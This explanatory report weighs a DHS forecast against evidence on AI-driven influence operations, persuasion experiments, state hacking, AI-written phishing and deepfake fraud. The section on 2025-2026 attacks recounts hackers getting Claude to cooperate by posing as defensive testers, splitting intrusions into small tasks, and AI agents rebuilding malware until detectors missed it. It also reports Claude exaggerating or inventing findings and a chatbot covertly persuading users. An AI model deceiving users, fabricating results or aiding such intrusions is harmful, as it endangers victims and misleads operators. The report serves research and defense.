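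In Taiwan, the greater worry was volume. Operators used AI to reword the same message many times, so that it looked like the opinions of many people and was harder for moderators to catch. AI also let them work in more languages and turn text into video. Daepp and colleagues therefore think local creators were held back by fear of the law, fear of losing their reputations, and the need for a fake to fit what people already found plausible. They reject the view that cost, quality and distribution held deepfakes back. People running anonymous accounts abroad have little to fear from a country's courts or from damage to their reputations.

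If that is right, the shortage of domestic deepfakes in 2024 is weak evidence of what foreign states will do. However, the study relies on interviews and did not measure whether the rewording changed anyone's mind. The DCWeekly survey is still the closest direct test of belief among American readers. In that survey, AI-rewritten propaganda was about as credible as copied propaganda, whereas DHS had called it "more believable."

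### Persuasion experiments and the 2026 midterms

Newer models are much better at changing minds, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

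AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

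Other work from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior as well as on opinions.

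In all these experiments, though, the researchers supplied the audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

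Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect probably had less time to fade. The three researchers conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

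An Iranian or Russian operator with a 2026 AI model could probably out-argue most Americans, but would still face the distribution problem of getting them to talk in the first place. Some may be trying, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations now use AI for two-way conversations. In 2023, DHS described synthetic text, images and audio, but not that method.

So far, the November 2026 midterms have produced more evidence that campaigns use AI content than that it sways voters. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected material from the websites, X accounts and e-mails of 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. They found that detectable AI content rose significantly over the period and that campaigns often failed to disclose it. They also cite a Wesleyan Media Project figure of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 cycle. Both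 the study and the spending figure concern domestic campaigns, and neither shows whether the content won votes.

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere now have access to superhuman persuasion, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. In September, Simon (2026) had made the milder claim, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in an experiment. Tadepalli's conclusion is a little too strong, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to see from outside, and US agencies gave the public no declassified warnings about foreign influence before this vote. An official account could take a long time, judging by the delays after the 2022 and 2024 elections.

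## Did AI make cyberattacks and fraud more effective in 2024?

Foreign hackers used AI chatbots during 2024, mostly for research, coding help and writing, but there is little sign that AI made their attacks larger, faster or harder to detect that year. AI did more visible harm in fraud, which the Assessment never linked to AI. Attacks like the ones DHS described, with AI carrying out most of the work, became known in 2025 and 2026, after the year the forecast covered.

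### What hackers asked chatbots to do

The best evidence from the period the assessment covers again comes from AI companies' records of how people used their products. In October 2024, OpenAI described three hacking groups, two Iranian and one probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT.

CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, is the closest match to the Assessment's statement about hackers testing AI on infrastructure. The group was known for attacking industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment in water systems, factories and power grids. Its victims included a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. Its members asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment, known security flaws and ways to disguise code, much of which they could have found with a search engine. Some questions pointed to targets in Jordan and Central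 Europe, but OpenAI did not connect any of the answers to an actual attack. DHS had written about AI-developed malware, but these hackers mainly used ChatGPT to look things up.

STORM-0817, also Iranian, used ChatGPT to fix code for fairly basic Android spyware that was not yet in operation. It also got help with a tool for collecting Instagram profiles, and seems to have tested the tool on an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

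SweetSpecter, the suspected Chinese group, asked about software flaws and for help with scripts. Meanwhile, it was sending spear-phishing e-mails to OpenAI's employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a file that would have given the hackers control of the computer. OpenAI's security systems blocked the messages.

OpenAI concluded that hackers' experiments had not led to "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware." It thought its models had given these groups, at most, limited help beyond what public tools without AI already offered. This only partly tests DHS's prediction of bigger and faster attacks, because AI could speed up hackers' work without any breakthrough, for example by helping them fix a program in ten minutes instead of an hour.

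Microsoft and OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, when they jointly exposed five state-linked groups. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, two were Chinese and the others came from Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft listed their common tasks as researching victims, improving code and getting help with languages. It had not found a significant attack that used the AI models it was monitoring. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft observed that attacks had grown in speed, scale and sophistication "alongside" the spread of AI, but this does not show that AI was the cause.

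Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), a study of how hackers had used its Gemini chatbot, supports DHS's assessment better than any other AI company's findings. Google found that AI let hackers work faster and in greater volume but had not given them new abilities. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that state-linked groups from more than 20 countries had used the chatbot. But the study examined how hackers worked, and it did not show that faster work led to more victims.

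The companies' reports are better evidence that hackers used AI than that AI made little difference, because the companies have an interest in playing down misuse and each can see only its own tools. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a meaningful share of hostile activity looks like ordinary requests to translate a text or edit some code. Earlier in 2024, security experts had found campaigns using malware that they thought AI had helped to write, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

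### The gravest intrusions of 2024

Attackers did not need AI to do serious damage. In February 2024, criminals used ransomware to shut down Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and payments to hospitals and pharmacies stalled across the country. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May that the attackers had used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. He did not attribute any part of the attack to AI.

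Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and obtained call records and the private communications of some people in government and politics. In guidance issued in December 2024, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies did not mention any role for AI in the intrusions. They wrote that the intrusions they had identified exploited existing weaknesses and that they had seen no novel activity.

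Nobody has documented that AI made a visible difference in these cases, but neither account rules out that the hackers used a chatbot. Investigators work from the traces on a victim's network, and a script written by AI looks much like one written by a person.

### AI-written lures

The evidence better supports DHS's fourth judgment, that spies were using AI for social engineering. The Iranian and North Korean groups exposed in February 2024 had used chatbots to draft text suitable for phishing. SweetSpecter later asked ChatGPT to reword a job recruitment message and to suggest subjects that would interest government employees. OpenAI did not report whether AI had written the e-mails that SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI staff.

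The February disclosure came five months after the Assessment, so the practice may well have been under way when DHS described it in the present tense. The targets match less closely, because DHS was writing about espionage against critical infrastructure and none of these lures clearly had that purpose.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part in the best-known hack of the presidential campaign. In an indictment unsealed on 27 September 2024, the Justice Department accused three men working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard of impersonating trusted contacts and building fake login pages to break into accounts belonging to people connected with Donald Trump's campaign. The men allegedly offered the stolen material to journalists and to people they associated with Biden's campaign. Prosecutors did not allege that the men used AI.

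AI could still plausibly have helped with the Trump campaign hack. Google had linked phishing attempts against people around both presidential campaigns to an Iranian group it calls APT42, and Google's study found that APT42 used Gemini to prepare phishing campaigns. But the study did not tie that use to the hack.

It is easier to test in an experiment whether AI makes phishing messages more effective. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked a link in an e-mail. Of those sent generic phishing messages, 12 percent clicked, compared with 54 percent of those sent messages that human experts had written for each recipient. When an AI tool researched each person online and wrote the message itself, 54 percent also clicked, and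 with some human help 56 percent did. The tool's research was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

With about 25 people in each group, a click rate of 54 percent has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The experiment therefore cannot show that AI was exactly as good as the experts, although the gap between personal and generic messages is too wide to attribute to chance. Clicking a link is also only the first step toward giving up a password. The results suggest that AI would mainly save time for spies who already write good lures, and would be much more help to those who send generic ones. It could also make it practical to send personal messages to targets who previously did not justify an expert's time.

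### Fraud

The theft from Arup, a British engineering firm, is the strongest single case from 2024 of AI making a deception work. In January, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's UK-based finance chief. The employee suspected phishing, then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

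The written message had aroused suspicion, which the video call dispelled. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall without AI, but staging this meeting without it would have been very hard. The case is a fraud, though, so it falls largely outside the four judgments.

National figures are much less informative. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) give later figures to compare with the Assessment's figure for e-mail fraud in 2022. IC3 is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims.

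| Year | Losses from business e-mail fraud | All losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over $2.7 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | $2.9 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.8 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $3.0 billion | $20.9 billion |

E-mail fraud hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while total losses rose by about 60 percent. Neither trend shows how much AI contributed, because the totals do not separate messages written by AI from messages written by people, and victims seldom know which kind they received. The totals also depend on how many people report a crime, how often banks stop a payment, and which scams are common. AI could have made fraudulent e-mails more convincing while companies got better at catching them, leaving the e-mail fraud total flat.

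On 3 December 2024, the FBI warned the public that criminals were using generative AI to commit fraud on a larger scale and to make their schemes more believable. It described cloned voices, fake video calls, and messages without the language mistakes that used to give scams away. It advised families to agree on a secret word. The warning included no estimate of how common these methods were.

The FBI first published a count of AI-related complaints in its figures for 2025. It recorded 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent of all losses). The average loss was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for complaints of every kind. The difference may be due more to the type of crime than to AI, since iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, which tend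 to be expensive anyway.

According to iTnews, the FBI said the true figures could be higher. Victims are least likely to recognize the best fakes, so those are also the least likely to be counted. But a complaint that refers to AI may concern something like a bogus AI trading program, which would inflate the figures. Without a count for 2024, these statistics can't show whether AI-enabled fraud grew during the year DHS was forecasting.

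### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, two years after DHS published the Assessment, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to run an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

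The hackers picked the targets and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Their software split the work into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Human operators approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

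This closely matched the speed and scale DHS had described. The hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools rather than new malware. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The campaign also wasn't especially stealthy, since Anthropic eventually detected its sustained activity.

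That November, Google (2025) reported that hackers were using AI-enabled malware in real operations, including tools that alter their behavior while running. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google, described this as experimentation, but it went a step beyond the AI-written malware that DHS thought hackers were testing in 2023.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, provides the clearest evidence on stealth. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The group also used AI to run much of its phishing, which supports the fourth judgment as well. Anthropic added that attackers could now, "at least in theory," get around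 detection faster than defenders could update it.

Other cases in the same report involve many victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

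Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted about fifty organizations. The group used AI to search for unknown security flaws around the clock, and one of its projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Summarizing Anthropic's findings, CyberScoop wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. This group is an imperfect example of this, because one of the students had already interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

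Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks have become. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

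The score adds these three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can score high with no known victims. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Most of the 832 users were still using AI to prepare attacks. Two-thirds had sought help developing malware, but only 54 had used AI to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered.

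Victims' complaints do not show a clear surge in cyberattacks so far. In the FBI's figures, complaints about ransomware rose 14 percent in 2025 and complaints about data breaches rose 24 percent, while complaints of all kinds rose 17 percent. These figures include attacks with and without AI, and they end before most of the 2026 cases.

The later attacks support the third judgment as a description of where AI was heading, but they came too late to confirm it for the year to September 2024. Anthropic believes the campaign it caught in September 2025 was the first documented cyberattack that AI carried out at scale and largely without human intervention. DHS had treated such attacks as current in its executive summary two years earlier.
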